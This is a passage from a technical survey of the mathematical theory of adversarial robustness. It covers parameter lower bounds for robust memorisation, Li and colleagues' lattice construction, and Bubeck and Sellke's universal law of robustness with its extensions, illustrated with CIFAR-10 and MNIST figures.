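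If the first layer has m units, with m < d, an input can move along a subspace of dimension at least d − m without changing any first-layer unit. When a perturbed origin and a perturbed eⱼ differ by a vector in this subspace, the first layer's output is the same for both, so the network gives them the same label. The possible differences fill a ball of radius 2δ = ρ around eⱼ. Therefore, in a robust network, the subspace must be at least ρ away from every eⱼ.

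That limits how small m can be. The squared distances from the d unit vectors to a subspace of dimension d − m add up to m, so at least one vector lies within √(m/d) of it. Hence ρ ≤ √(m/d), or m ≥ ρ²d. Each of these units has d incoming weights, which gives at least ρ²d² parameters. Adding layers can't help, because the first layer has already discarded the information. With d first-layer units, a network can test whether any coordinate exceeds 1/2, and that rule is robust for every ρ below 1.

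The networks behind the upper bounds use the same geometry. They project the data from d dimensions to m, which leaves the radius of each ball unchanged but shrinks the distances between examples by a factor of about √(m/d). The balls therefore stay apart as long as ρ is below roughly 0.4·√(m/d). The networks then divide the projected space into a grid, number the cells, and look up each cell's label with the memoriser of Vardi and colleagues. For small ρ, Kim and colleagues can take m as low as log n. For larger ρ, they need m to be about ρ²d and use about m² parameters per example, for a total of about n·ρ⁴·d². When n exceeds d, the width of these networks matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so any saving would have to come from reducing their depth.

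### Two examples that control many labels

The last term in Kim and colleagues' bound comes from the VC dimension. If two training examples of opposite classes are at v and −v, where the first k coordinates of v are each +1 or −1 and the rest are 0, then they are 2√k apart, so s = √k.

Let eⱼ be the jth unit vector, with j at most k. If the jth coordinate of v is +1, then v − eⱼ has a zero in that position and ±1 in the other k − 1, so eⱼ lies √(k − 1) from v. If the coordinate is −1, eⱼ lies the same distance from −v. If δ is at least √(k − 1), a robust network must give eⱼ the label of the nearer training example. We can therefore force any labelling of the k unit vectors with only two training examples by choosing the signs in v.

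With n/2 such pairs placed far apart, a design that can robustly memorise every dataset can give nk/2 points every possible labelling. Its VC dimension is therefore at least nk/2, so p is at least of order √(nk). The largest k that works is 1/(1 − ρ²) rounded down, and it cannot exceed d.

This part of the bound grows noticeably only when ρ is near 1. At ρ = 0.7, k still rounds to 1, so this part implies no more parameters than plain memorisation needs. For images with 3,072 coordinates, the full √(nd) bound applies only when ρ is at least 0.9998, where balls of different classes nearly touch.

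### The numbers for CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues measured class distances in the ℓ∞ norm, so the ℓ∞ bounds apply. Their figures for CIFAR-10 give δ = 0.031, s = 0.106 and ρ = 0.29. Kim and colleagues' width bound still holds under ℓ∞, so the first layer needs at least ρ²d, or 263, units. That is about 810,000 parameters, roughly 250 times the 3,300 for plain memorisation. The comparison is rough because the 3,300 figure omits constants and logarithmic factors.

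Above ρ = 1/2, the ℓ∞ bound jumps to d units in the first layer. If the layer has fewer, moving the input in some nonzero direction doesn't change the layer's output. When that direction is scaled so that its largest coordinate, the jth, is 1, half of the scaled vector lies within 1/2 of eⱼ in the ℓ∞ norm, which is too close if ρ exceeds 1/2. SVHN's images of house numbers have the same dimensions as CIFAR-10 images and a ρ of 0.66, so their bound is 3,072 units and 9.4 million parameters.

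Kim and colleagues' upper bounds under ℓ∞ apply only up to ρ = 1/√d, which is 0.018 here. Their proof encloses each ℓ∞ box in an ℓ2 ball, and in 3,072 dimensions a box's corners are so far from its center that the balls overlap even when the boxes are small. The best upper bound at ρ = 0.29 is therefore Yu and colleagues' 1.84 billion nonzero parameters, more than 2,000 times the lower bound.

The range in which robustness provably needs no extra parameters has little practical importance for such images. Under ℓ∞ it ends at ρ = 1/(5nd), or a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the smallest possible change to an 8-bit colour value is 1/255, or about 0.004. Even at ρ = 0.018, where the lower bound begins to rise above the number of parameters needed without robustness, δ is about half of one colour step.

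The lower bounds apply to a network design that must be able to memorise every dataset with the given n, d and ρ. CIFAR-10 is one such dataset and might need far fewer parameters. For example, if a hyperplane separates two classes by a wide enough margin, a single unit can classify them robustly in any dimension.

The step from units to parameters also assumes that every unit has its own weights, but a convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image. A layer with 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels passes the width test with only 448 parameters, because it has 16,384 outputs on a CIFAR-10 image.

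It is also hard to check how small a network can be and still robustly memorise a given dataset. Yu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer of two units can do so.

In practice, trained networks seem to have enough capacity for robust memorisation. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that deep networks can fit adversarial examples even when the labels are random. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was also robust on most of its training photographs, but on fewer than half of the new ones. If a lack of capacity explains its lower robustness on new photographs, robustness on new photographs must need far more capacity than robustness on the training set.

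### Robustness on new inputs

For new data, A and B are again the full sets of possible inputs in the two classes, now inside the cube where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues showed that if the half-separation is s, a ReLU network with about ((1 − ρ)s)^(−d) parameters can have zero robust error. The number of parameters grows exponentially with d because the network approximates the distance-based classifier throughout the cube.

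Separation alone, however, isn't enough to determine how many extra parameters robustness needs. Li and colleagues also proved that for some sets with the same half-separation, a network needs exponentially many parameters in d just to have zero standard error. Ordinary networks of manageable size classify photographs accurately, so photographs must have some structure that these sets lack.

They therefore assumed in addition that a hyperplane separates the classes, so that a linear classifier with d + 1 parameters has zero standard error. Their main theorem concerns small s and any ρ strictly between 0 and 1. It states that there are linearly separable sets with half-separation s on which every ReLU network with fewer than about

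(2s)^(−(d−1)/6)

parameters has a robust error above some positive constant. The test distribution must not neglect any part of the sets, since a network could otherwise ignore the difficult inputs.

The theorem holds however small ρ is, whereas robustness on a training set needs no extra parameters when ρ is small enough. The difference comes from the lattice that Li and colleagues use in their proof.

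### A labelling hidden in the last coordinate

Let K be 1/(2s) rounded down. Li and colleagues place a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, each of which takes the values 1/K, 2/K, …, 1. The grid has G = K^(d−1) points. Give every grid point a label φ of +1 or −1 in any way at all, and set its last coordinate to

1/2 + t·φ

where t is a tiny positive number. With d = 2 and s = 0.106, K is 4, and the data are four points in a row, each slightly above or slightly below the line at height 1/2.

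The hyperplane at height 1/2 separates the classes, no matter how irregular the labelling is. Points of different classes also have different grid positions, so they are at least 1/K apart, which is at least 2s. Both assumptions of the theorem therefore hold.

An adversary with radius δ ≥ t can set the last coordinate to exactly 1/2. The classifier must then compute φ from the grid position alone. We can make t small enough for an adversary with any given positive radius to do this, so a small ρ doesn't help.

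The tiny offset is a fragile feature that leaks the label, like the extra coordinate in Nakkiran's construction. Here, though, the robust classifier has to reproduce an arbitrary table φ instead of computing a hard function. Without the offset, even standard classification would require the table.

### Counting the labellings

Li and colleagues prove that small networks cannot reproduce every possible φ. Suppose that for each φ, some network with at most M parameters is robust on at least 90% of the points. These networks may have different architectures, but a bound on VC dimension applies to a fixed architecture, so the proof embeds them all in one larger "enveloping" network, whose weights can be set to compute the same function as any of them. A network with M connections has at most about M layers of at most M units, so an envelope with about M³ parameters suffices.

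If the networks were robust on all the points, the envelope could produce all 2^G labellings of the grid positions, and its VC dimension would be at least G. Allowing 10% errors breaks this argument, because the network for each φ may fail on different points.

Li and colleagues get around this by counting subsets that contain half of the grid points. For each φ, the network labels at least 0.9G points correctly, and every half-size subset of those is correct throughout. Add up these subsets over all 2^G choices of φ. The same subset with the same labels can come up for at most 2^(G/2) different φ, because only the labels outside the subset are free to vary. Dividing by this number gives a minimum for how many different labelled subsets the envelope gets right. Spread over all subsets of half the points, this means that at least one subset receives at least

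( 2 × 0.4 / 0.5 )^(G/2) = 1.6^(G/2)

different labellings. A class with a small VC dimension cannot produce so many, and the known limit implies that the envelope's VC dimension is at least 0.05G.

The VC dimension of a ReLU network with M³ parameters is at most of order M⁶, so M must be at least of order G^(1/6). This is where the 6 in the theorem comes from. The method works for any family of models whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, including networks with sigmoid units, though the exponent may differ.

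Varying the dimension shows when the bound matters. The half-separation is fixed at 0.106, the value measured on CIFAR-10, so K = 4, and constants are again left out.

| Dimension d | Grid points, 4^(d−1) | Parameters needed, 4^((d−1)/6) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 31 | about 10¹⁸ | about 1,000 |
| 61 | about 10³⁶ | about 1 million |
| 91 | about 10⁵⁴ | about 1 billion |
| 3,072 | about 10^1849 | about 10^308 |

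At d = 7, the bound is lower than the eight parameters of a linear classifier. By about 60 dimensions it is in the range of real networks' parameter counts, and by about 90 it exceeds many of them. At the dimension of CIFAR-10, no physical computer could store a robust classifier for the worst labelling.

### What would make real data easier

The last row of the table also shows that the construction is very unlike photographs. The labelling φ is a lookup table with 10^1849 independent entries, which no natural process could have produced or stored. If a circuit the size of the human visual system could compute φ, a network could be robust without being exponentially large, by rounding the first d − 1 coordinates to the grid and computing φ from them.

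Most of the 2^G possible labellings are nevertheless hard. Each labelling agrees with only about 2^(0.47G) others on at least 90% of the points, and small networks produce far too few labellings to come that close to most of the 2^G. As with Nakkiran's hard functions, this is weak evidence about photographs.

A typical φ also places nearly every input as close to the opposite class as the separation allows, because an interior grid point has 2(d − 1) neighbours one step away along an axis and about half of them belong to the other class. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, the separation of 0.212 is the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled images in the training set. If most images are farther than that from any differently labelled image, or if large regions contain only one class, a robust boundary could be much simpler than the lattice requires.

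The lattice also can't distinguish the capacity hypothesis from the data hypothesis. If φ is random, training examples reveal labels only at the grid positions they occupy, so against an adversary who erases the offset, even a learner of unlimited size can only guess the labels elsewhere. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, found a general link between the width and the data needed for networks with one hidden layer. For some distributions that need a width of at least W, any such network that minimises the training loss on fewer than about W examples generalises poorly. They also found that when robust memorisation of the training set is much harder than plain memorisation, the robust accuracy of these loss-minimising networks on new data can have a low upper bound.

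Li and colleagues studied one escape themselves. The thousands of pixel values in an image may depend on far fewer underlying quantities, so that the data lie on a curved surface of dimension k inside the d-dimensional cube. Handwritten digits, for example, have 784 pixels, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that about 10 numbers nearly describe them. For suitable surfaces they proved that about

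( (1 − ρ)s/√d )^(−k′)

parameters are enough, where k′ is of order k·log d. This bound is exponential mainly in k rather than d. It assumes, however, that the adversary's altered input must also lie on the surface, and a real adversary can change pixels in any direction.

They also proved a lower bound for surfaces whose curvature meets a certain condition. Some pair of sets on the surface with half-separation s requires at least about

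( 2s·√(d/k) )^(−k/2)

parameters for low robust error. They describe this as exponential in k, but it exceeds 1 only if 2s·√(d/k) is below 1. With d = 3,072 and CIFAR-10's separation, that happens only when k is above about 138. At k = 160 the bound is a few hundred parameters, at k = 200 about 100 million, and at k = 300 about 10²⁵.

For MNIST, the expression exceeds 1 only when k is more than 425, far above 10, so the lower bound is uninformative for these digits. The upper bound isn't much help either, because with k′ = 10·ln 784 it allows about 10¹³⁴ parameters. The lower bound also doesn't require that a small network can classify the sets accurately without an adversary, so even a large lower bound doesn't show that robustness is what makes the network large.

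Li and colleagues conjectured from their theorems that robust test accuracy is low because practical networks have limited expressive power, rather than because of the training algorithms. The theorems show that separation, linear separability and an easy standard classifier do not together guarantee a small robust network. But they do not establish whether photographs have further structure that would make one possible.

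### Robust on the training set, accurate elsewhere

Even if no network of practical size can be robust on new images, adversarial training still produces networks that fit their training examples robustly and classify new, unaltered images well. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, explained how a network of moderate size can do both. They assume that the classes are more than 2δ apart and that some network of size polynomial in d is accurate but not robust. Call this network h. From it they build a classifier that

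- gives the training label at every point within δ of a training example;
- gives the answer of h everywhere else.

The classifier is robust on the whole training set. It is also accurate on new inputs, because a new input within δ of a training example must have the same label as that example. But on most new inputs, it is as fragile as h.

A ReLU network can approximate this classifier with about nd parameters beyond those in h. The network computes the distance to each training example and uses a pair of ReLU units to switch between the stored label and the answer of h. Li and Li also extended the exponential lower bound to this setting, so for some distributions this classifier has moderate size, while any classifier that is robust on new data must be exponentially large.

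Li and Li then analysed the training process on artificial inputs made of patches, exactly one of which carries the signal for the label. They proved that adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network with width of order nd goes through three stages and ends in robust memorisation, with good standard accuracy but poor robust accuracy on new inputs. The proof covers only this artificial data.

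Their account fits the large gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy, but memorisation can't be all that happens on photographs. Suppose h were an ordinary CIFAR-10 network like the one Yang and colleagues trained, which had no robust accuracy on new photographs. Patching it around the training examples would leave its robust accuracy on new photographs at or near zero. Adversarial training raised that accuracy to about 43%, so the trained network must have learned something robust that carries over to new photographs.

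## The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is about a typical random sample, whereas Kim and colleagues' lower bounds apply to network designs that must handle every dataset, and Li and colleagues' exponential bound needs a very unusual labelling. If the labels contain some noise, then with high probability no small network both fits the sample very closely and is smooth. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured a similar law for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. Bubeck and Sellke's universal law covers any class of functions that varies smoothly with p bounded parameters, including deep networks.

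### The theorem and its assumptions

Take n independent training examples with labels between −1 and 1, and let f be a function with real-valued outputs. Its training error is the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the examples. With high probability, every f in the class satisfies

if training error ≤ σ² − η, then L ≥ (η/σ)·√(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms

L is the Lipschitz constant of f in the ℓ2 norm, and η is how far f's training error falls below the noise level. An exact fit has η = σ², so the bound becomes σ·√(nd/p). The 2021 conference version has η where the later version has η/σ. The later bound is stronger because σ is at most 1.

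The theorem requires that the parameters be no larger than some polynomial in n and d, and that a small change in them change the output only slightly at every input. These conditions limit how many noticeably different functions the class contains. A single parameter of unlimited precision could encode a whole training set. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law.

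The law also requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry with a moderate constant c, which fixes the scale of L. For example, Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate have c = 1. Each input has length close to 1, and any two are usually about √2 apart. A function that outputs +1 at one and −1 at the other must have L of at least about 2/√2 ≈ 1.4, so a function with an L of 1 or 2 is about as smooth as a useful function can be.

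Photographs of cats and dogs together might well fail the isoperimetry assumption. A smooth function could be near 1 on all the cats and near −1 on all the dogs, and so never be near its average. The theorem therefore also allows mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as one for each kind of image. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) states that the mixture can have on the order of n/log n components.

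The remaining assumption is that σ² is positive, so that the labels contain something no function of the input can predict.

Fitting below the noise level takes about n parameters, and doing so smoothly takes about nd. The bound on L is of order √d when p is near n, and falls to a constant only when p is near nd. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves that fitting below the noise level takes about n parameters. If p times a logarithmic factor is below about nη²/1,024, the class almost never contains a function with training error below σ² − η. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, had already noticed that a class needs about this many parameters.

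This does not contradict Vardi and colleagues, who show that a network can memorise n labels with only about √n parameters. Those parameters need so many digits that the logarithmic factor in the bound becomes large enough to offset their smaller number.

### What the bound gives for MNIST

MNIST has n = 60,000 and d = 784, so nd is about 47 million. The table gives the bound on L for an exact fit, without constants or logarithms. In the middle column, the labels are coin flips, so σ² = 1. In the last column, 1% of otherwise predictable labels have the wrong sign, so σ² = 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04.

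| Parameters p | Bound on L, labels all noise | Bound on L, 1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 5.6 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 million | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The number of parameters needed for a smooth exact fit is of order σ²nd, so it depends heavily on the amount of noise. The familiar figure of nd treats σ² as a constant. With 1% of labels wrong, the bound reaches 1 at about 1.9 million parameters rather than 47 million.

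The dropped constants matter even more. Peter gives an explicit version in which √(nd/p) is multiplied by η/512 and divided by the square roots of c and a logarithm. With coin-flip labels, c = 1 and p = 60,000, the lower bound on L is less than 28/512, or about 0.055, which is no use because L has to be about 1.4 anyway. He did not try to optimise the constants, so the theorem is better read as a law of growth than as an estimate for a particular dataset.

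A large L also doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, since f may be steep only far from the data.

The squared error also matters because it fixes the scale of f. If only the sign of f counted, dividing f by 100 would divide L by 100 and leave every prediction unchanged. For classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) considers L together with the average confidence of the predictions, and again finds that about nd parameters are necessary.

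### Why a smooth function rarely fits random labels

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and f has to fit them exactly. Fix a function f before drawing the data, and let m be its average output. Since +1 and −1 are 2 apart, m is at least 1 away from one of them. Say it is +1. Isoperimetry with t = 1 then gives

Pr[ f(x) = 1 ] ≤ 2·exp( −d/(2cL²) )

About half the training examples have the label +1, and the labels are independent of the inputs. So the chance that f is right on all of these examples is at most

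( 2·exp( −d/(2cL²) ) )^(n/2)

which is roughly exp(−nd/L²), apart from constants in the exponent.

For Gaussian inputs with MNIST's n and d, c = 1 and L = 5, the function outputs 1 with probability at most three in ten million. To fit the sample, it must output 1 on 30,000 independent inputs, which has a probability below 10^−195,000. In high dimensions a smooth function is almost constant on almost all inputs, so it can't repeatedly produce two different labels.

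The factor d comes from isoperimetry. Without it, a fixed function could output +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and so fit n random labels with probability 2^−n, however large d is.

### From one function to a whole class

Training chooses f after seeing the data, so we need to bound the probability that any function in the class fits. Suppose the class contains N functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most L. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most N times the bound for a single function. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless log N is at least of order nd/L².

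A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so the proof replaces the class with a finite grid. Let W be the diameter of the set of allowed parameters, and let J be the most that the output can change per unit change in the parameters. Peter chooses grid points about η/(16J) apart, all of them smooth functions. Every smooth function in the class is then within η/16 of some grid function at every input. If the original function beats the noise level by η, its neighbour on the grid still beats it by η/2. The grid has at most

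(48WJ/η)^p

points, so log N is at most p·log(48WJ/η). Comparing this with nd/L² gives L of order √(nd/p), with the logarithm in the denominator.

The bound on the parameters enters here through W and J. The logarithm is modest when W and J are polynomially large. But in a deep network, the effect of changing an early weight can grow by a constant factor at each later layer, and log J then grows in proportion to the depth.

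If the weights are 32-bit numbers, the class is already finite, with at most 2^(32p) functions, and the union bound applies directly. For coin-flip labels and L = 5 in the example above, this gives a minimum of about 20,000 parameters. Memorising 60,000 coin flips with no smoothness requirement takes at least 60,000 bits, or 1,875 such parameters. In this idealised case, smoothness provably raises the minimum by a factor of about eleven. Using nd/L² without constants would give a minimum of 1.9 million parameters.

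### Labels that are only partly noise

Real labels are mostly predictable, and training rarely fits them exactly. For the general case, let g(x) be the average label at x, and let z = y − g(x) be the noise. Since f − y = (f − g) − z, averaging over the training set gives

avg (f − y)² = avg (f − g)² − 2·avg z(f − g) + avg z²

On a large sample, avg z² is close to σ². If the left side is at most σ² − η, then avg z(f − g) must be at least about η/2, because avg (f − g)² cannot be negative. The noise has mean zero at every input, so avg z·g is close to zero, and avg z·f must be at least about η/2. So f's error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise. Allowing for sampling error, Bubeck and Sellke show that avg z·f is at least η/4.

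Now write f as its average m plus a fluctuation f − m. The product m·avg z is small, because positive and negative noise nearly cancel over the sample. The fluctuations must therefore supply at least η/8 of the correlation. Isoperimetry keeps them to a size of about L/√d, and their products with the noise have mean zero, so for a fixed function the average of n such products is typically of order L/√(nd). The chance that it reaches η/8 is at most

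2·exp( −η²nd / (6,561·cL²) )

The union bound over the grid then gives the law as before.

The proof must treat m separately. Whether avg z is close to zero does not depend on f, so the proof can count the probability that this condition fails once for all the functions, instead of multiplying it by N. That probability is about exp(−nη²/512), which doesn't shrink as d grows. If it had to be multiplied by N, the proof would fail once log N exceeded nη²/512, and would not cover networks with more parameters than examples.

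For a mixture, the same argument works with a separate average for each component. The noise has to cancel within every component, so the number of components must be small compared with n.

### A smooth fit from n bumps

Bubeck and Sellke show that the law is nearly the best possible by placing a bump at each training input. Suppose the inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1. One version of their function is

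f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ·max( 0, 1 − 2‖x − xᵢ‖ )

Each bump has height yᵢ at its own training input and falls to zero at a distance of 1/2. If all the inputs are at least 1 apart, the bumps don't overlap, so no matter how noisy the labels are, f fits them exactly and L is at most 2.

Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are very likely to be that far apart. Almost all pairs are nearly at right angles, at a distance of about √2. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022) incorrectly describes almost all of the points as a full diameter apart. With d = 784, two points are closer than 1 only if their inner product is more than 14 standard deviations above its mean. Even one such pair is extremely unlikely among the 1.8 billion pairs in a sample of MNIST's size.

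Specifying f takes n(d + 1) numbers, in line with the law's nd for a constant L.

Fewer parameters are enough if L may be larger. The inputs can be projected onto a fixed subspace of dimension k, for instance by applying a random rotation chosen in advance and keeping only k coordinates. Distances shrink by a factor of about √(k/d), so the bumps must be narrower and L grows to about √(d/k). The function then needs about nk parameters. Setting p = nk turns √(d/k) into √(nd/p), which is the trade-off in the law. With k = 100, the sample above would need about 6 million parameters, and L would be roughly 2.8 times as large. The projected points stay apart only if k is well above log n, so the construction works for p between roughly n log n and nd.

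"Nearly the best possible" still allows a wide gap between the lower bound and the bump construction at this scale. For coin-flip labels and L = 2, the counting argument for 32-bit weights gives a lower bound of about 130,000 parameters, while the bumps use 47 million.

The bumps also show that the law requires little of a classifier on new data. A new random input is about √2 from every training input, so f outputs 0 there whatever the correct label is, even though f is smooth and fits the training set perfectly.

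### The law as a generalisation bound

Bubeck and Sellke also interpret their result as a bound on overfitting. No function of x can have an average squared error below σ² on new data, because the noise is unpredictable. A function with training error σ² − η therefore has an error at least η higher on new data. Any upper bound on this gap also limits how far the training error can fall below σ².

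For bounded functions with p parameters, the usual limit on the gap is about √(p/n), ignoring logarithms. It comes from asking how well the best function in the class can correlate with n random signs. A smooth function has much less scope for this, because after subtracting its average it varies by only about L/√d. The limit for smooth functions is therefore about

L·√(p/(nd)) + 1/√n

where the last term comes from the average of the function. If the gap is at least η and the last term is negligible, then L must be at least η·√(nd/p), which is the 2021 form of the law.

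With MNIST's n and d and 600,000 parameters, the usual limit is about 3.2, which is useless because a function that always outputs 0 has a squared error of at most 1. For functions with L = 2, the new limit is about 0.23. A smooth network can therefore have ten times as many parameters as training examples and still be unable to fit much noise.

This reading is fairly favorable to small smooth networks. With far fewer than nd parameters, they can't overfit by much, so their training error is a fair estimate of their error on new, unaltered inputs. However, they can't push the training error well below the noise level.

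### Distillation and pruning

Engineers often train a large network and then distil it, which means training a small network to imitate the large one. Distillation is still subject to the law, because the bound holds for every function in the small network's class, regardless of how training found it. Suppose a smooth network with 47 million parameters fits the noisy labels, and a student with 600,000 parameters imitates it. If the student fits the labels equally well, its L must be much larger. It can remain smooth only by fitting the noise less closely, which may do no harm.

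Pruning a network after training sets most of its weights to zero, and the positions of the surviving weights can carry information about the training data. Kumar and colleagues extended the law to pruned networks by replacing the parameter count p with an effective count, the number of surviving weights plus the information their positions carry about the data. In small experiments, networks pruned using the results of training memorised more noisy data than equally sparse networks pruned before training, as this count would predict.

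However, the positions of the surviving weights can't hold much information. Suppose 5% of ten million weights survive. There are about 2^2,900,000 ways to choose them, so their positions hold at most 2.9 million bits, or just under 6 bits per surviving weight. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, the value of each surviving weight normally counts for at least 6 bits. The positions can therefore at most about double the effective count, so pruning doesn't avoid the law either.

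### Why the labels must be noisy

The conclusion is false without label noise. If the label is the first coordinate of x, the function f(x) = x₁ fits any number of examples exactly. It has Lipschitz constant L = 1 and belongs to a linear class with d parameters. The noise term z in the proof is then zero for every example, so f doesn't need to correlate with noise to fit the labels.

If we add noise to these labels, f(x) = x₁ is still small and smooth, and its training error is about σ². Only a function with training error below σ² needs the extra parameters. The law therefore implies that a smooth function has to be large if it fits the noise in its training labels, but not that a robust classifier has to be large.

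The noise need not be fresh each time someone labels an input. Suppose a coin flip fixes the label of every possible input once and for all, as in a typical version of Li and colleagues' lattice. The label is then a definite function of the input, but a sample of distinct inputs is statistically identical to one with pure noise. For most such labellings, the law's conclusion still holds for any class chosen in advance. Bubeck and Sellke similarly, though tentatively, interpret σ² as the difficult part of a real problem, which even reasonably good models get wrong. The theorem doesn't cover this interpretation, because the difficult part may have a structure that a small smooth function could capture.

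Kumar and colleagues argue that networks usually fit below the noise level in computer vision. They point to networks with near-perfect test accuracy whose training loss is lower than their test loss. But test loss includes learnable mistakes as well as noise, so a training loss below it may still be above the noise level, σ². They also note that large language models see each training example only once, so these models do not interpolate and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

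Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law's conclusion. They regard *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) as confirming this suggestion. In that paper's experiments, stopping early kept robust test error lower than training to the end did. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the robust test error of an adversarially trained network fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a radius of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

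This agrees with the theory but hardly tests it. Rice and colleagues used robust error on held-out images to choose when to stop training, and the comparison involves neither σ² nor L. The network they stopped early was also the same size as the one they trained to the end, so the experiment doesn't show that early stopping lets a smaller network be robust.

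## Extensions of the law and the conditions it needs

Bubeck and Sellke proved the universal law for functions with bounded parameters, inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, and squared error. Later work has relaxed each of these conditions. The results differ in how much of the factor d they keep. This factor is why a smooth fit needs so many more parameters than an ordinary one.

### Networks with unbounded weights

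Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's original conjecture puts no limit on the weights. It concerns two-layer networks with m hidden units and any Lipschitz activation function. The inputs are random points on a sphere or suitably scaled Gaussians, and the labels are coin flips. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all n examples has

L ≥ (constant)·√(n/m)

Each hidden unit has about d weights, so p is about md, and √(n/m) is the same as √(nd/p). A smooth fit would therefore take about one hidden unit per training example.

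The universal law implies this for bounded weights, up to logarithms. The three-layer counterexample of Bubeck and Sellke shows that deeper networks need the bound on the weights, but it left the two-layer case open. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, a preprint from July 2026, proves the conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, except for a logarithmic factor. For ReLU networks that fit the labels η below the noise level, the bound is

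L ≥ c₀·η·√( n / ( (m + 1)·log(C₀(m + 1)nd/η) ) )

where c₀ and C₀ are constants.

The usual proof places a finite grid over the weights, which is impossible if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo avoids this problem by showing that a smooth two-layer ReLU network never needs large weights. A ReLU unit is flat on one side of a hyperplane and rises steadily on the other, so it has a kink along the hyperplane. If the jth unit is αⱼ·relu(uⱼ·x − tⱼ), where uⱼ has length 1, then crossing the hyperplane in the direction uⱼ changes the unit's slope by αⱼ.

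Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. Two different hyperplanes are parallel or meet in a set of dimension d − 2, which has zero area within each. So some point on the jth hyperplane lies on no other unit's hyperplane. Near that point, all the other units are linear, and crossing the hyperplane changes the slope of the whole network by αⱼ. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L lies between −L and L, so |αⱼ| is at most 2L.

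For example, 10,000·relu(x) − 10,000·relu(x − 0.001) never exceeds 10, because the two units nearly cancel. But its slope between 0 and 0.001 is 10,000, so L is 10,000. Two units on the same hyperplane can cancel completely, but then a single unit, or none, can replace them. Once all such units are merged, L limits the size of every remaining weight. A finite grid then covers all the smooth networks, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

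The argument breaks down for inputs on a circle, where each kink occupies only two points and kinks from different units can coincide. That hardly matters for images, but the failure for smooth activations is more serious. If φ is a smooth activation, the two-unit network

( φ(u·x + h) − φ(u·x) ) / h

approaches the derivative of φ as h shrinks. The function can stay smooth while its output weights, 1/h and −1/h, grow without limit.

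For general activations, Shmalo has a different argument that works only for very narrow networks. A network with one hidden unit and an added linear term depends on the input only through two weighted sums, so the training examples can be treated as points in a plane. With n points in a disc, many pairs with opposite labels are only about 1/√n apart, which forces L to be of order √n. This proves the conjecture for one hidden unit when n is large enough compared with d. With more units, the points can spread out in more dimensions, and the bound soon becomes too weak.

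It is also unclear how closely real networks can approach the bound. Shmalo constructs a network with 2n hidden units that fits any labels with L below 5, provided the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. For networks much narrower than n, nobody knows whether L can be as low as √(n/m). Shmalo also trained networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions with coin-flip labels, using a penalty that favoured a small L. At widths of 24, 96 and 384, the estimated L was 5.5, 4.9 and 4.8, while √(n/m) was 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7. Making the network 16 times wider cut the theoretical minimum by three quarters but the estimated L by only 14%. This doesn't show that the bound is loose, because training may have missed smoother solutions.

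### Inputs without isoperimetry

Isoperimetry is hard to check for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, which appeared at the peer-reviewed conference ICML in 2023, drops it entirely. Wu, Huang and Zhang allow any distribution on a ball of radius 1, in any norm, including ℓ∞. With W again the diameter of the parameter set and J the output's sensitivity to the parameters, their bound is roughly

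L ≥ (η/32)·√( n / (p·log(36WJ/η)) )

The factor d has disappeared because, without isoperimetry, a function's output doesn't concentrate more strongly around its average as d grows. There is still some concentration, since on a ball of diameter 2 the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L can vary by at most 2L.

Wu, Huang and Zhang suggest that p of order n may therefore be enough for a robust fit on general data. They point out that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. That is about 20 times the number of training images but far below nd, which is 154 million. However, a weaker lower bound means only that this proof can't rule out a robust fit with fewer parameters, not that fewer are enough.

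The bound also constrains smoothness very little. Peter's result on fitting below the noise level, which holds with or without smoothness, requires p times a similar logarithm to be at least about nη²/1,024. Substituting this into the formula above gives a lower bound on L of at most about 1. Any function on this ball that outputs +1 at one input and −1 at another already has L ≥ 1, because the inputs are at most 2 apart.

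Wu, Huang and Zhang say their bound proves Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's conjecture for bounded weights. But they state the conjecture with the number of parameters p in place of the number of hidden units m. Since each unit has about d weights, their bound is about √d times weaker than the original conjecture.

They also prove a bound that doesn't involve the parameters at all. Any function that fits below the noise level, whatever its size, has

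L ≥ (constant)·η·n^(1/d)

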